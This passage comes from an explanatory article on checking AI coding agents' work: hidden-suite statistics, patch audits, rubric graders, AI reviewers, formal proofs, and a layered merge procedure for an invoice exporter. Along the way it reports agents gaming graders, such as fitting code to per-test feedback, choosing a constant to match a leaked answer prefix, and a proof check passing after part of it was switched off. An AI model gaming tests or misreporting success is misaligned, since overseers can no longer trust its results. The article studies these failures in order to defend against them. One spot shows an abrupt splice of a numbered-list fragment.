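The rule of three holds for one program, fixed before the tests run. Suppose instead that an agent can submit up to k versions, and that after each failure it hears only that the suite failed. That message is the only thing it learns about the tests, so the versions it will try, one after another, don't depend on which tests the suite contains. If each version fails on a share θ of inputs, the chance that at least one passes n random tests is at most k(1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

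θ ≈ (3 + ln k) / n.

With 300 tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% for one submission to 2% for 20 submissions and 3.3% for 1,000. A large random suite therefore loses reliability slowly if the agent learns only whether each submission passed or failed.

The argument no longer holds if the grader reports the result of each of the 300 tests, because there are then 2³⁰⁰ possible messages after each submission. The agent can work out individual tests and fit its code to them. Even a small hint can be enough. Luo and colleagues describe a run in which the agent knew the first six characters of the correct answer. It chose an arbitrary constant that produced a matching output, and the grader passed it.

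Real hidden suites become unreliable sooner than the formula suggests, because they are often small and their tests weren't randomly sampled. But feedback is useful, and BOBA-Bench's agents repaired far more failures when they knew the names of the failing tests. A team can use one suite for feedback and keep a second for the final decision. The second suite needs replacing once the agent has learned much from it.

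### Auditing tasks before using them

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tested how easily wrong patches could pass the tests. A model tried to write such patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and Rajan ran each passing patch and the human fix to compare their behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%.

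These rates show what an attacking model can get past the tests, not how agents normally behave. The model saw the fail-to-pass tests and part of the human fix. Without the fix, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%. A patch that behaves differently can also be acceptable. When Sonnet 5.5 saw part of the fix, it produced a patch that differed on an input mentioned in the bug report for only 21.8% of the tasks.

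Ordinary runs produce fewer wrong patches, but still enough to matter. Rajan examined 873 patches from one coding agent's training data that had passed their tests. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on a case the issue described, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong. In a second training set, the figure was 5.4%. On the leaderboard of DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, the audit confirmed 12 wrong patches out of 1,344 that had passed. These figures are based on models' verdicts, with no human labels.

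Repairing weak tests was harder than finding them. Of 105 new tests that models wrote to block wrong patches, 65 (61.9%) also rejected the human fix. In a run without a filter, a model judge rated seven of eight tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan therefore recommends running each new test twice, to confirm that it passes on the reference fix and fails on the wrong patch. With this rule, the audit produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the first training set.

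The model calls used in the SWE-bench checks cost $14.36. Manual repair costs much more. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and Rajan still found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. This kind of audit needs a reference fix, so it suits benchmarks and training data better than new requests.

### Linters and written rubrics

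A linter checks code against fixed rules without running it, usually in seconds, and reports problems such as unused variables or functions above a complexity limit. It would have caught the undefined name `SympifyError` in one of the wrong patches that passed SWE-bench. But an agent can meet a complexity limit by splitting a clear function into confusing pieces.

A model can check qualities that fixed rules can't capture by grading a patch against a rubric, a written list of criteria. One criterion for the calendar refactoring might be "Every function that needs the leap-year rule calls `is_leap`."

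*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Google's engineers tested a rubric grader on 115 patches that had already passed their tests. A model drafted a rubric for each bug from the known fix, two experts revised it, and another model applied it. Where the human raters agreed, the grader's agreement with them was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human raters rejected about a fifth of the patches the grader called valid and 94% of those it called invalid. On the patches that divided the raters, kappa fell to 0.57. This is good evidence that a rubric can catch false passes, but these rubrics were based on known fixes, which a new task wouldn't have.

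Broader questions of quality are harder to grade. In *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026), models counted problems in 100 patches on 18 dimensions of code quality, and their counts had correlations of 0.395 to 0.684 with the judgments of two experienced Java developers. In *Trace2Eval* (2026), a model given the same rubric as human graders didn't match them well enough until the researchers revised its instructions over several rounds.

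The grader in *SWE Atlas* gave the same verdict in all five repeats on 99.2% of items, but this consistency doesn't prove the verdicts were accurate, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

Good rubrics also take time to write. *DoGBench* (2026), which tests documentation, reports that one maintainer's rubric took 30 minutes to an hour to build, and that maintainers had different priorities. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) saves that time by having an agent explore the repository and write the criteria. But if the agent misunderstands the request, the rubric will contain the same mistake.

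### Can agents replace human reviewers?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that most changes no longer need a human reviewer. He claims that agents can now look for bugs, enforce style, pass on knowledge and keep the team aware of changes more cheaply than human reviewers can. Review takes 10–15% of developers' working hours at large organisations, and replies often take more than a day. He also cites research at Microsoft that found human reviewers rarely catch deep logic errors.

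He mainly objects to requiring people to approve the code that agents write. Agents produce patches faster than people can read them, so the review queue grows and reviewers start approving anything that looks plausible and passes its tests. He would have independent agents approve routine changes and keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code.

The argument about human attention is persuasive, but the case for agents as reviewers is much weaker. Monperrus presents no new experiment, and much of his evidence is that agents resolve most SWE-bench tasks. That result measures whether agents can pass tests, while review is meant to catch what the tests miss.

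Direct measurements of model reviewers are less favourable. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best systems found about a third of the known defects, and the study concludes that agents should assist human reviewers rather than decide what to merge. A reviewer can also make useful comments while missing most defects. Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful 78.0% of the time, yet it found only 8.1% of the defects. In BOBA-Bench, model reviewers were barely better than chance at telling correct implementations from incorrect ones.

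Monperrus recognises that a model reviewing code may miss the same mistakes it makes when writing code, and suggests requiring several different agents to agree. That could help, but only if their errors differ. Three reviewers that each missed two-thirds of defects would together miss about 30% if their errors were independent, but still 67% if they all missed the same defects.

None of this shows that a tired human reviewer would do better than an agent. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that agents and people often comment on different aspects of a change, which is a good reason to use both. An agent can review every patch and back each objection with a failing example where possible. People can focus on changes where a mistake would be serious or the design matters. For other changes, agent approval alone shouldn't yet be enough if the team would be unhappy to discover a problem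 later.

### Proving the code correct

Formal verification replaces sampled inputs with a mathematical proof that the code meets a precise specification. A program called a proof checker, such as Lean, then verifies every step. The specification for the leap-year function could be:

For every year y, `is_leap(y)` is true if and only if 4 divides y and either 100 does not divide y or 400 does.

Nobody could prove this for Patch C, because 2100 is a counterexample. *ai coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* argues that more tests can never give the same assurance as a proof.

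A proof shows only that the code meets its specification, though, and the specification can be wrong or too weak. With a rule that no century year is a leap year, the checker will accept a proof for a function that gets 2000 wrong. If the only requirement for a sorting function is that its output is in order, a function that always returns an empty list meets it. The proof checker needs protection as well, since Rajan found a Lean task that accepted a submission after part of the checking had been switched off.

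For most software, writing the specification is the hard part, and a proof that the code's output is correct doesn't show that the code is fast or readable. Formal verification therefore makes most sense for small, critical parts with stable requirements, such as encryption or the rules for who can see which data.

### A combined stopping condition

Suppose a company wants its invoicing program to let customers download their invoices for a chosen period as a CSV file, a simple table that spreadsheets can open. One existing test requires the download page to be unavailable. The user removes that test before the run, so the agent has no reason to edit any existing test. The condition could then read:

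The instructions for a coding task can require more than passing the existing tests. For example, an agent working on an invoice exporter could be told to change only `src/invoices/export.py` and put new tests in `tests/test_export.py`. Before changing the program, the agent would write a test for the request and show that it fails. It would also add a property-based test to check that reading the exported file back gives the same invoices, whatever the customers' names contain. The agent would submit its work when the new tests, the existing tests and the linter pass.

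After the agent submits its patch, a script it cannot edit rejects the patch if it changes any file other than the two permitted ones. The script then copies those two files into a clean repository with the original tests and no network access, and reruns everything in step 4. Next, it runs the held-back tests and reports only "pass" or "fail" to the agent. After a second failure, the task goes to a person. A different model reviews the patch against the request and the project's guidelines, and must give evidence for each objection. Finally, a person checks who can download which invoices, reads the reviewer's objections and decides whether to merge.

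IF THE WORK CANNOT BE FINISHED
10. Retry a failed command twice. If the fault persists, or a test
    contradicts the request, stop and report the evidence.
11. Stop after 40 turns and list what remains.
```

| Part | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New test that fails first (2) | A patch that doesn't add the feature | A misreading shared by the test and the code |
| Property-based test (3) | Names with commas or quotation marks that break the table | Invoices from the wrong period |
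| Existing tests and linter (4) | Known regressions, undefined names | Behaviour that no test covers |
| File limits (1, 5) | Edited tests and unrelated changes | Hard-coded answers in the permitted file |
| Independent rerun (6) | False reports of success, changes to the test setup | Anything the tests don't check |
| Held-back tests (7) | Code fitted to the visible tests | Requirements that nobody thought to test |
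| Model review (8) | Duplicated code, some remaining bugs | Probably most subtle defects |
| Human review (9) | A customer being able to download another's invoices, poor design | Mistakes that are hard to see by reading |
| Exits (10, 11) | Endless runs, and pressure to fake a pass | Giving up on a task that was possible |

The full procedure would be excessive for a spelling correction, where steps 4 to 6 are probably enough. For invoices, a leak of customers' data could do far more harm than losing an hour of somebody's time.

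Even the full procedure can't catch a mistake that everyone involved shares. Suppose the company's customers want invoices listed by payment date, but the person who wrote the request assumed they wanted the issue date. The agent's code and the tests could both match the request, both reviewers could approve them, and the company would learn of the mistake only when a customer complained.
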